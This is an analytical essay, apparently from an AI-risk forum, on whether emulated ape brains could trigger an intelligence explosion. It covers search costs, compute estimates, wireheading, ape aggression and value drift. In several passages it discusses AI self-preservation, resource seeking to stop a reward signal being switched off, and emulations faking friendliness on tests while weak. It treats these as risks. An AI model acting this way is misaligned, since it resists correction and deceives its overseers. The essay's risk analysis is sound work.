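An owner who doesn't understand the emulation could still improve it by trial and error. One forum essay proposes that human uploads do this to themselves with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many copies, changes each a little at random, tests them all, keeps the best and repeats. The essay argues that this could probably start an intelligence explosion even if nobody knew how brains produce intelligence.

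The obvious cost is the damaged copies, because the average random change to a brain makes it worse. Suppose that a fraction p of changes are helpful. The chance that at least one of n altered copies is better than the original is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured how often a change to any brain helps, but if, for illustration, one in a thousand did, an experimenter would need about 3,000 altered copies to have a 95% chance of finding an improvement. A hundred successive improvements would take about 300,000 copies, nearly all of them no better than their parent and many of them disturbed or in pain. Small improvements would also need many repeated tests, because a copy can do well by luck.

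According to the essay, the people willing to run such a search on themselves would probably be those who aren't horrified by making broken copies of their own minds, and they may also be less cautious than most. An ape could not refuse. Only the law and the experimenters' consciences would restrain the search, and the experimenters would be damaging apes rather than copies of themselves.

For humans, the essay suggests long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds can help redesign the search and limit unintended changes in what they want. It also suggests stopping once the uploads are somewhat smarter than people and letting them research safe AI by ordinary means. Until the search has nearly reached human level, neither precaution is available with an ape, and people would have to notice every change in temperament from the outside.

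A search also selects for any trait that raises test scores. The copies that scored best when working for simulated fruit might simply be the greediest, as with Tryon's "bright" rats. An experimenter could reduce this problem by changing the rewards from test to test.

The more basic difficulty is choosing what to vary. A chimpanzee's brain probably has tens of trillions of synapses, and a blind search that varied the strength of each one separately would almost never find a useful combination. Evolution worked by changing genes, which are far fewer, and a single gene can affect the growth of millions of neurons in a coordinated way. To search efficiently, an experimenter would need similar controls, such as one setting for the size of a region and another for how fast its synapses change.

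Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithms have at most a few thousand distinct working parts, because only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and they have to specify the rest of the body too. A search over a few thousand settings might be practical, but somebody would have to identify the parts first, which is the reverse engineering the search was meant to avoid.

So the search probably needs an emulation that its owners partly understand. This is a problem for the ape story, since people who know which settings control an ape's learning may be able to use that knowledge without the ape.

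### What partial emulations would teach

Many people who study AI risk worry about this more than about any finished emulation. After the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on machine superintelligence, researchers held two days of workshops on which technologies would be safest to speed up. One participant later wrote that everyone there had wished uploads could come before AI, because they trusted an accurate copy of a person more than a mind written from scratch. But the neuroscience needed for uploading also seemed extremely likely to produce neuromorphic AI on the way, which would have neither a human upbringing nor human emotions. The group's best guess was that nobody should accelerate work on emulation. The deciding reason was that such work would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner.

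The mechanism doesn't require anyone to finish an emulation. A team works for years on the parts of a brain, and anyone building AI can use each part the team understands well enough to simulate. A model of how synapses change over several hours, for example, might suggest a better learning rule for artificial networks. An AI based on only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes, and it could be just as unlike an ape.

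Teams that fill the gaps in their data with machine learning would make emulation even harder to distinguish from AI. They might train the missing parts until the whole system performs well, and the result could behave like the animal for half a minute and then diverge from it. Such a model would fail as an emulation but could still be useful as an AI. Other researchers have suggested skipping the brain's mechanisms and training a network to imitate recorded brain activity, much as language models learn to imitate text.

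In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes argues that useful parts of a brain are much easier to replace than to explain. His best example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how the cells produce their rhythm, but Byrnes says he could write a program that outputs a rhythm in a single line of code. He thinks an engineer can do the same for any useful circuit, however tangled its mechanism, by understanding what it achieves and writing a program that achieves it.

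He is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and act. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he places the instincts. An instinct may have no tidy explanation, because it might have been useful in 500 situations an ancestor commonly met and harmful in another 499. If he is right about both, engineers will be able to copy an animal's capacity to learn before they can copy its fear of strangers or its attachment to its mother. An AI produced by an ape project would then have very little of the ape's motivation.

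McCluskey doubts that intelligence is that simple, as his view of mouse emulations shows. Hanson agrees, and in *The Age of Em* he expects emulations to live through many subjective centuries before anyone writes human-level AI from scratch. The lobster example doesn't settle the disagreement, because a rhythm is easy to specify exactly and therefore easy to program, while nobody can specify what the cortex computes with similar precision. Byrnes calls his own view a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. The brain's design may also work well only with neurons that behave like the brain's own, which would make it of little use in other hardware.

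AI progress since then has made Byrnes's view that general learning has a compact description more believable, because engineers have built very capable systems with fairly simple learning rules and a great deal of computing. But they had little detailed help from neuroscience, so it is less clear that AI still needs whatever an emulation project would discover. Some people think it does. Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, aims to find the brain's "core algorithm", according to one of its neuroscientists.

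Byrnes guesses that any period with uploads but without brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most. McCluskey's bonobo needs between one and ten years to reach human level, so it would have to be near the fast end of that range to get there before brain-like AI. Byrnes also believes that mice and apes use roughly the same learning algorithm in the cortex. If so, researchers could learn most of what they need to build brain-like AI from a mouse, and might build it before anyone scans an ape.

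An ape takeoff therefore requires that people understand the emulation well enough to improve it but not well enough to build something better without it. There may be a period when this is true, particularly if the cortex depends on thousands of details that engineers can copy and adjust but can't yet explain. I don't expect that period to last long, though it could if McCluskey and Hanson are right about how complicated intelligence is.

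### An emulation that works on itself

In Templeton's story, the enhanced chimpanzees eventually take over the research. The usual reason for expecting this of a machine comes from Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability. A mind that chooses actions by their expected results will notice that it can alter itself and that the benefits of a good alteration last, so it will want to become more capable even if its goal has nothing to do with intelligence. Bostrom calls such aims instrumental, because the mind pursues them for the sake of something else, and he also counts survival and acquiring resources among them.

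A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. Let p be the chance that the mind gets what it wants as it is now, q the chance after an improvement, V the value it puts on success and C the cost of the improvement, including the risk that it goes wrong. Improvement is worthwhile if

(q − p) × V > C

For an emulated ape that wants food, p is already close to 1 because its owners supply the food, so the ape has very little to gain. Bostrom makes a similar qualification, that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own.

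An emulated ape that cared about rank or safety would have more reason to want a stronger mind than one that cared only about food, provided it understood that a stronger mind would help. An animal can eat until it is full, but there is always a rival to outrank, and chimpanzees put a lot of effort into alliances that raise their status. Fear could also be a strong motive if the emulation realised that its owners might delete it.

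That is a large proviso. An emulated chimpanzee would not know that it was software, and it would understand its synapses no better than a living chimpanzee does. Omohundro argues that a system without a good model of itself would be strongly motivated to build one. But the system would already have to understand that it has a design and that changing the design could help. Even a human upload would struggle to understand its own code, although it could at least read papers by the people who wrote the scanning software.

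The argument also assumes a mind that cares about distant results. Apes can save a tool overnight, but they discount delayed rewards steeply. Alexandra Rosati and colleagues reported in 2007 that chimpanzees offered two pieces of food at once or six later would wait about two minutes for the larger amount, and bonobos a little over one. In the usual model of such choices, an animal will wait up to (m − 1)/k for a reward m times larger, where k measures impatience. The chimpanzees waited about two minutes for three times the food, so 1/k is about one minute for them. A chimpanzee would then wait about an hour and forty minutes for a reward a hundred times larger, and the reward for a year's research would have to be roughly 500,000 times what it could have immediately.

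I wouldn't put much weight on that last figure. In the same study, people were less willing than chimpanzees to wait two minutes for food, yet people carry out research that takes years. They can do this because they can describe a distant goal, divide the work into stages and get paid or praised along the way. Human researchers also want food, safety, company and status, so animal motivations don't prevent self-improvement in a mind that can plan and has colleagues. The main thing an ape lacks is the ability to see how research on its own brain would serve those motivations.

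Self-improvement is therefore a poor explanation of how an ape emulation would reach human level, though it explains much better what might happen afterwards. Nearly all the early improvements would have to come from the emulation's owners or from a search. Once the emulation could understand an explanation of what it was, Omohundro's argument would begin to apply to it about as well as it applies to a person.

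### Access to its own reward

A mind that can edit itself might also find an easier way to be satisfied. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported the discovery that made the guided rats possible. Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received a pulse through an electrode in its brain, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022). The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the pulse itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. In later experiments, some rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, according to a caption in Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* that draws on Olds's own account.

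The stimulation gave the rat nothing it needed. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024) reports a similar, more recent experiment, in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and appetite. Rats that were not short of water drank more when drinking switched on the light. When the researchers replaced the water with empty bottles, the rats licked those to get the stimulation.

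If an emulation could reach the software that computes its own reward, it might stimulate itself, like a rat with an electrode in its brain, and lose interest in everything else, including its own improvement. People who write about AI call this wireheading, after the wires in the rat experiments. An emulated ape would be at greater risk than the rat in some ways, because an electrode reaches one small area, whereas a program could set every reward neuron to its maximum and switch off whatever normally makes an animal tire of a pleasure.

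The rat evidence is less dramatic than popular accounts suggest, however. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes earlier studies in which rats chose stimulation over food even when they starved. In one of the best known, from 1965, rats could get food for only one hour a day, and during that hour they had to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation. The same paper reports that rats given continuous stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle for up to six weeks lost some weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight steadily. The paper says this "unambiguously" refutes the old idea that the rewarding effect overrides the need to eat. It does show that the stimulation itself need not starve a rat. But these rats received stimulation whatever they did, so they never had to give up a meal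 to get it. An emulation that controlled its own reward would be more like the rats that had to choose.

Letting animals choose directly between rewards gives better evidence. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, offered rats sugar pellets or brain stimulation at various frequencies. The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference. Yet when each reward was used in a separate task, stimulation kept the rats more engaged and made them choose the larger reward more consistently. An owner could therefore use artificial reward to keep an emulation working without necessarily addicting it.

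Omohundro thinks a rational machine would avoid wireheading because it would judge a change to itself by its current goals. A mother ape that wants her infant to be safe does not get what she wants by merely feeling that it is safe. But this reasoning protects only a mind that can foresee what the change would do. The rats learned by accident that pressing a lever felt good and then pressed it again, and an ape emulation that explored its own controls by trial and error would probably learn the same way.

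A more intelligent wirehead might keep striving. Bostrom points out that a machine that cares only about its reward signal could still want resources and security to prevent anyone from turning the signal off. The effect of wireheading therefore depends on when it happens. An ape emulation that learned to trigger its own reward signal early would most likely do nothing else, like Olds's rats pressing their lever, and its owners would restore an older copy. One that learned to do so after it could plan years ahead could go on improving itself to protect its reward signal.

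Owners could avoid the problem for a while by denying the emulation access to its own reward system. That works as long as people do the research. It becomes much harder if the owners want the emulation to take over the research, because an animal's reward system is part of how it learns, and a researcher improving the brain will eventually need to change that system.

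## How fast a takeoff from an animal emulation could go

As long as people do the research, they also set its pace. Bostrom's relation shows why, once the effort is divided between the emulation and everyone else:

rate of improvement = (outside effort + the emulation's own effort) / recalcitrance

A chimpanzee emulation can't study brains or write software, so it contributes almost nothing to its own improvement, and making it 10% smarter doesn't speed up the next 10%. To double the rate of improvement, its owners have to double their effort or find changes that are half as hard to make.

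Even a very useful system can be a long way from crossover. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose its engineers make searching the internet 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save only 0.05% of their time, which speeds up their next improvement by about as much. An ape emulation that found patterns in financial data would likewise add little to research on ape brains, except through the money it earned.

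The guide also compares two imaginary projects that both start with a tenth of the world's capacity and grow at the same rate. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other depends mostly on outsiders. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly, and the dependent one does not reach crossover until its capacity matches the world's. A project built on an ape emulation would be an extreme case of the dependent kind.

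### The last technology to arrive

An emulation needs scans, neuron models and computers, and the pace after the first success depends on which of these is ready last. This argument comes from work on AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined the claim that cheap computing will lead to human-level AI within a few decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg explains what he and Shulman think follows if hardware or software limits AI progress.

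If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They won't be able to run many more copies until they get more hardware, which will limit growth at first. If software is the obstacle, computers keep improving while the programmers are stuck. Once the programmers succeed, they can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. Sandberg calls this excess capacity a hardware overhang. He concludes that an early takeoff would be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt. He adds that emulations could have an overhang too, if neuroscience is the obstacle.

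Hanson similarly argued in 1994 that if governments delay uploading, the transition might be more sudden, because computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

Computing power is less likely to be the last requirement met than it seemed a decade ago, because the main shortage now is data for the neuron models. If scanning comes last, one good scan is enough, because its owners can copy the file. If the models come last, some of the spare computing power may first be used for unfinished emulations. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any research able to produce a really useful human emulation would produce powerful partial ones along the way.

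An ape emulation matters most under an AI moratorium. A moratorium could also create a very large hardware overhang, because data centres full of AI chips would have few other uses. Whether that is enough for a takeoff from ape emulations depends on how many chips each one needs.

### The cost and speed of an emulation

The 2026 essay that estimated scanning work in microscope-years also estimates how much computing power a human emulation would need, using fairly detailed neuron models with five electrical compartments each. Updating all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second would take the processing power of about 200,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a program could update each synapse only when a spike reaches it. The essay estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient.

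Memory then becomes the limit. The computer must store the strength and recent history of every synapse, even idle ones. This takes several petabytes, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The essay's central estimate is that a human emulation would need 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate assumes that engineers can discard many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits for brains of mammalian size.

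The emulation would run at about five times real time at most. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. To run at N times real time, the computer has to finish each step in

100 / N microseconds

Calculating the state of the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step, so 20,000 chips could not run the emulation at even ten times real time. Adding more chips would reduce the work each one does, but at 100 times real time a step would last about as long as a message's round trip across the network. Even five times real time is optimistic. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion much simpler neurons on 14,000 chips ran at about 1/120 of real time.

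Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, assumed that an emulation's cost would rise in proportion to its speed, up to about ten million times human speed. This doesn't hold for a large cluster of today's chips, though it might for some future computer. Slowing an emulation down doesn't save much, because a mind that runs at half speed needs half the processing power but about the same memory (AI Impacts, *Time flies when robots rule the earth*).

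Nobody has published comparable figures for an ape. The table scales the human estimate by neuron count, which assumes that a neuron needs the same amount of memory in every species.

| | Neurons | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 million | 16 | $33 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6,500 | $13,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | 20,000 | $40,000 |

Each chip handles about the same number of neurons in all three cases, so the chimpanzee emulation is also limited to about five times real time. Even at full speed, it would cost $2,600 for each hour it experienced, while a skilled human worker costs about $200 an hour. The emulation could not earn enough to cover its costs, so its owners would have to fund its improvement with money from elsewhere.

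### A thousand chimpanzees

Suppose that experimenters make 1,000 variants of a chimpanzee emulation, each with a different change to how its brain grows or learns. They then rear each variant for five years of its own time, so that the change has a chance to show its effect. At five times real time this takes one year. Each variant costs

$13,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ $114 million

and the whole generation costs about $114 billion. It needs 6.5 million chips, about a sixth of the 40 million H100-equivalents that the essay expects the world to have at the end of 2026.

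Templeton imagined running a thousand such trials in perhaps a day. If each trial lasts two years of the ape's time, the computer would have to finish each step in 0.14 microseconds, in which light travels about 40 metres. On the hardware assumed here, the trials would take nearly five months and cost $46 billion. That is still much faster than anyone could rear a thousand living chimpanzees, but too slow and expensive for the casual experimentation that made Templeton's plan attractive.

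The number of generations matters more than the cost of each one. If only one change in a thousand helps, as in the earlier illustration of blind search, a generation of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one improvement. A hundred successive improvements would then take about 160 years and $18 trillion. The cost per generation would also rise as the brains grew, reaching $350 billion at human size.

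McCluskey estimates that raising a bonobo emulation to human level would take one to ten years, which leaves time for one to ten such generations. That could be enough if the experimenters already know roughly which changes to make and only need to adjust them. A blind search couldn't succeed in that time at these speeds, and even an informed search would need a budget that only a government or a very large company could provide.

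### What would make the search faster

These figures depend heavily on assumptions about the neuron models, the hardware and the tests. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the search | Time per generation | Cost of 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | $114 billion |
| Rearing at real time, by human carers | 5 years | $570 billion |
| Neuron models 600 times lighter | 1 year | $190 million |
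| Computing 10,000 times cheaper | 1 year | $11 million |
| One-hour tests of adult copies | 12 minutes | $2.6 million |
| Mice, reared for two months | 12 days | $10 million |

Nobody knows how detailed the neuron models have to be. Sotala cites Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for a human upload. The 2026 essay's central figure, after the reductions it applies, is slightly below the bottom of that range. At the top of the range, an emulation would need more than ten million times as much processing as the essay's figure, and no one could afford a search. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain's abilities is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 600 times less than the essay's figure. If engineers could reduce both processing and memory by that factor, a large university could pay for a generation of emulated chimpanzees.

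Researchers would probably train a small artificial network to imitate the detailed simulation. According to the essay, this could work for the next few seconds of behaviour but is doubtful over months or years, and a search over ways of learning needs the imitation to stay accurate for years. A compact network that learned as well as a chimpanzee would be close to neuromorphic AI, and its makers might no longer need the chimpanzee emulation.

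Hardware would get cheaper without any effort from the emulation's owners. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, it falls by a factor of about 10,000 in twenty years. A chimpanzee first emulated in the late 2040s, around Schons's date for a human, would then cost a little over $1 an hour to run. This illustrates the overhang argument, since twenty years of delay in neuroscience would cut the cost of a search from $114 billion a generation to $11 million. Chips designed for brain simulation might reach that cost sooner. But memory prices have lately fallen much more slowly than the price of processing power, and if computing prices halve only every three years, a generation in the late 2040s would still cost about $1 billion.

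Shorter tests would have the largest effect. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a commenter suggests that an hour in a carefully designed environment might reveal an organism's fitness about as well as its whole life does, which would speed up simulated evolution by a factor of about 100,000. One-hour tests of adult chimpanzee emulations would cut the blind search from 160 years to less than two days, which is faster than Templeton imagined, and reduce its cost to about $400 million.

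But short tests can only find changes that help immediately. A change to how quickly existing synapses adjust might show up within an hour, but extra cortex would be useless until it had formed connections and learned something, which takes years in a child. The toddlers in Herrmann and colleagues' study did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems, so an experimenter who tested only those problems at that age would have had no reason to select the human design. A laboratory could use short tests to discard the many obviously damaged variants and rear only the rest, which would save a lot of money but wouldn't shorten the year of rearing.

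As the last row of the table shows, a laboratory could raise 30 generations of mouse variants in a year for about $300 million. That is less than the price of rearing three chimpanzees. A mouse is much further than an ape from a human-level mind, and the savings disappear as its brain grows. But mouse emulations may exist for decades before ape emulations do, and many more groups could afford to experiment on them. On cost alone, McCluskey's relative lack of concern about mice looks mistaken, though he may be right that no affordable series of changes leads from a mouse to a human-level mind.

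### From human level onwards

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall once human-level emulations exist. Before that, progress depends on expensive scanning and image processing. Afterwards, people can improve the emulation by editing software and organising copies into teams, until the easy gains run out or regulators intervene. If an ape were emulated first, scanning would stop being an obstacle much earlier, when that first emulation was made. By the time the ape emulation reached human level, its owners would have spent years on editing and selection and used up many of the easy gains.

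The same applies to hardware. The guide argues that buying more computers is a poor reason to expect a sudden jump at human level, because a project would already have bought as many as were useful on the way there. A human emulation could be an exception, since it might be fully capable from the start, while many chips were still idle. An ape emulation that reached human level through a search requiring a lot of computing power would probably already be using most of its owners' chips.

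An emulated ape might also improve rapidly by reading what people have written, but it would first have to learn to read well, which might not happen until late in the takeoff. Even at five times real time, an education that takes a person 20 years would still take four. The owners could then make as many copies of the educated ape as their hardware allowed.

In a 2008 online debate about emulation, one participant described what might happen next with a simple model. Let s be the total research done so far, measured in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

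ds/dt = h × e

where e rises as research makes the emulations more efficient. For an ape that cannot do research, e is zero and extra hardware adds nothing. When the ape becomes able to do research, e jumps, and the owners can turn over the whole search cluster to it. The 6.5 million chips could run 325 emulations with brains of human size. At five times real time, they would do the work of about 1,600 people.

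Suppose that the project has already used 5,000 researcher-years, and that doubling the total research doubles e. The total then grows exponentially, doubling in

0.69 × 5,000 / 1,600 ≈ 2 years

This would be a moderate takeoff, in which 1,600 outside researchers would still contribute as much as the apes did at first. If computing were instead 10,000 times cheaper and the owners spent the same amount, their chips could run about three million emulations, which would do the work of 16 million people. The formula then gives a doubling time of about two hours.

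That second result is unrealistic as a forecast, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten, since some experiments can't begin until others have finished. *Superintelligence 6* mentions a similar objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, that slower processes soon limit what faster thinking can achieve. Here, the slow process would be testing new minds. If an improved brain has to grow up before anyone can tell whether it works, each round of improvement takes a year, however many researchers there are. A takeoff in days would need improvements that can be tested almost immediately, such as more efficient code for running the same minds.

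The assumption about e may also be too generous. If each doubling of research raises efficiency by less than a factor of two, as often happens once the easy discoveries are gone, the growth rate falls over time. A human emulation would face the same limits as an ape emulation, but it would be able to do research from the start and wouldn't need a search first.

### Competition from AI

The search would compete with AI systems that already do some AI research. People still direct that research, so these systems are probably short of crossover too, but they are far closer to it than an emulated animal, which could not read.

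AI is also much cheaper to run than an emulation. The 2026 essay estimates that a frontier model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while a human emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times the cost. The essay also estimates that each running copy of a frontier model needs 8 to 16 chips, so the chips for one chimpanzee emulation could run 400 to 800 copies.

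If AI development continues, an animal emulation would almost certainly arrive during a takeoff rather than start one. AI systems might then supply the outside effort in Bostrom's relation, and an ape emulation could improve very quickly without contributing to the work. But those systems would already be more capable than the ape, so there seems to be little reason to improve it except out of curiosity or for the ape's sake.

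An ape emulation could start a takeoff only under a moratorium on AI. Governments would also have to let somebody run millions of AI chips during the moratorium, and be able to check that the chips were simulating chimpanzees. With hardware like today's, getting from an ape emulation to human level would probably take decades, or several years if the experimenters were well informed and very rich. If computing were much cheaper, many more groups could afford to try, but they would still need time to rear the apes.

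## Whose values a takeoff would start with

Years of rearing by their owners would shape what emulated apes want as well as what they can do. An ape mind that became more capable than people would also have drives inherited from its species, though its owners would have changed those drives, deliberately or not, by selecting and editing copies. The inherited drives are the easiest to study, because field biologists have watched wild apes for more than sixty years.

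### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Templeton's ape could be a chimpanzee or a bonobo, and McCluskey picked the bonobo. The two species are equally closely related to humans, but chimpanzees kill their own kind far more often. In *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) combined five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees (58 observed, the rest inferred or suspected) and one suspected killing by bonobos.

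Males made up 92% of the chimpanzees that attacked, and about two-thirds of the killings were attacks on another community. In those attacks, the killers typically outnumbered the other side eight to one. Killing was no more common where human disturbance was greater, although some anthropologists had blamed the violence on people clearing forest or feeding the animals. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill to get rid of rivals when the risk to themselves is low.

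How much more often chimpanzees kill than bonobos depends on the chimpanzee population. Eastern chimpanzees killed at about thirty times the bonobo rate, while western chimpanzees killed at only about twice that rate, and the difference between western chimpanzees and bonobos could easily be chance. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killing was rare at Taï, a western site, even in the years when many more chimpanzees lived there. Nobody knows how much of the difference between eastern and western chimpanzees is genetic, so it's unclear whether scanning a western chimpanzee would be safer.

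Bonobos are no less aggressive than chimpanzees in everyday life. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues followed 12 male bonobos and 14 male chimpanzees and counted every charge, chase and physical attack that involved them (*Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, 2024).

| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| Years of observation, added up over communities | 426 | 92 |
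| Killings observed, inferred or suspected | 152 | 1 |
| Aggressive acts per hour involving a male (median) | 0.085 | 0.24 |
| Share of males' aggression carried out with other males | 13% | 1% |

The bonobos were more aggressive than the chimpanzees but less dangerous, because the males almost always acted alone. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male chimpanzees may pick fewer fights because an opponent can call in allies and because the males need each other to defend their territory.

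Zoos give a fairer comparison because chimpanzees and bonobos live there in similar conditions. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) found no overall difference in aggression between the species in observations of 22 zoo groups. Chimpanzee males were more aggressive than chimpanzee females, while bonobo females were much more likely than chimpanzee females to attack males. Aggression also varied a great deal between groups of the same species.

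Female bonobos keep males in check by acting together. According to the Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* (2025), 85% of observed female coalitions were directed at males. In *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos*, Pashchevskaya, Kjærland and colleagues (2025) describe several females violently attacking an adult male of their own group while most of the others, including some of his close relatives, stood by.

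The clearest remaining difference is in how the two species treat strangers. Neighbouring bonobo communities sometimes spend days together, grooming each other and sharing food. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception from August 2024, when four females and a male attacked a mother from a neighbouring community. Her 52-day-old infant ended up with the attackers' group and died the next day. The researchers don't think the bonobos meant to kill the infant. An adult female carried the infant for a day, apparently tried to nurse her, and kept the body for two more days.

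Chimpanzees can attack even other chimpanzees they know well. The largest known community, at Ngogo in Uganda, began to divide in 2015 and had split into two groups by 2018. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* reports that between 2018 and 2024, one group attacked seven adult males and 17 infants from the other in a series of lethal raids. The study's lead author told Live Science that the attacks continued in 2025 and 2026.

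### An ape with the upper hand

The most worrying detail in the field data is the attackers' eight-to-one advantage in numbers. Chimpanzees kill cautiously, attacking when they are unlikely to get hurt, and a takeoff would give an emulated ape a far greater advantage over people than any raiding party has over a lone neighbour. If the emulation kept this inherited tendency, its good behaviour while it was weak would be little evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

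An ape's capacity for raiding might not carry over to its emulation. Drives respond to cues, such as the calls of strange males near a border, that an emulation in a data centre might never meet. The emulation could also satisfy its drives in ways that no wild ape has tried, as people do when they sweeten food without sugar. If it wanted high rank, it might be content to dominate other emulations, or it might want people to submit as well. Humans also inherited a capacity for raiding, and most live peacefully among strangers, but they rely on laws and customs that an ape would have to learn or accept.

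The bonobo is still the better choice, though its advantage is smaller than its reputation suggests. Much of the restraint on a male bonobo comes from the females around him, and an emulation of one male would not include them. Emulating a group of twenty would cost about $260,000 an hour, based on the earlier estimate for a chimpanzee. A single female would be cheaper and probably safer, since even among chimpanzees, females acting without males killed only young infants.

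### Value drift

By the time an ape emulation reached human level, its temperament might no longer be typical of its species, because modifying a mind or selecting among its copies can unintentionally change what it wants. This is called value drift, and the forum essay that proposed an evolutionary search over human uploads considers it a central danger. Its author argues that nobody understands brains well enough to select for intelligence without also changing values.

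The mechanism is familiar from animal breeding. Suppose that, among the altered copies in one round of a search, test scores have a correlation r with some trait of temperament, such as aggressiveness. If the owner keeps a copy whose score is S standard deviations above the average, its aggressiveness will on average differ from the norm by

r × S standard deviations

The best of 1,000 copies would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If aggressiveness had a weak correlation of 0.1 with that score, it would rise by about 0.3 standard deviations in a round, which an owner could easily miss. After a hundred rounds it would have risen by about 32 times the standard deviation among one round's copies. Even with no correlation, chance differences in the chosen copies would typically add up to about 10 standard deviations, in an unpredictable direction. An owner could reduce the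 drift by testing temperament in every round and rejecting copies that had changed, but only for traits that somebody thought to test.

The essay is more hopeful about the outcome than most writing on AI risk. Its author expects an AI written from scratch either to have the right goals, which would be about as good as possible, or to cause human extinction. An upload begins with human values, and if a search corrupts them only partly, the result could be much worse than the best outcome but still much better than extinction. The author adds that uploading also makes outcomes worse than extinction slightly more likely, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

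That middle ground is harder to count on with an ape. A chimpanzee shares some human concerns, such as affection for its young, play and company, but as far as anyone knows it has no concern for people it has never met. The essay also predicts that an improved upload would eventually become clever enough to prevent further drift in its own values. The values it had at that point would become permanent, and they would be a distorted version of what people want if the upload was human, or of what apes want if it was an ape.

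### The tame foxes

Drift can be fast, because temperament responds quickly to selection. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia from 30 males and 100 females taken from fur farms. His team put a hand into each cage and bred the foxes that reacted with the least fear. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they chose about the tamest 10% of each generation. Within ten generations some foxes sought out human company, and today's tame line greets people much as puppies do. The same institute also bred an aggressive line, so selection can push temperament either way.

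Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that farmers in eastern Canada had bred since the 1880s, as Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) show in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. A photograph from 1922 shows one of the farm foxes lying calmly in a man's arms. Belyaev was therefore selecting among differences that already existed. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, draws the same conclusion from how fast they changed. Popular accounts wrongly describe the experiment as the domestication of a wild animal in ten generations. When Belyaev tried the method on wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up.

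Lord and colleagues also doubt the supposed side effects of tameness, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, some of which had appeared in foxes in Canada before the experiment. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that their criteria were too strict, while *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that domestic animals share such traits but offers another cause. Neither side denies that the tame foxes inherit their friendliness, which is the result that matters for an emulation. Unlike Belyaev, the owners of an ape emulation would first have to create differences in temperament among identical copies, but they could test each copy's reaction to people thousands of times.

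Selection for tameness may also change less than it seems. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, reports that domestication mostly changes how much provocation an animal needs before it acts, and leaves its basic motivations in place. Junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, became calmer when researchers bred them to fear people less, but were just as keen to perch and bathe in dust. An ape bred to be friendly might likewise still care about rank but need more provocation to act on it. An ape with human intelligence might also realize that its owners delete unfriendly copies, and a test of friendliness would then partly measure how well it could pretend.

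### Raised by people

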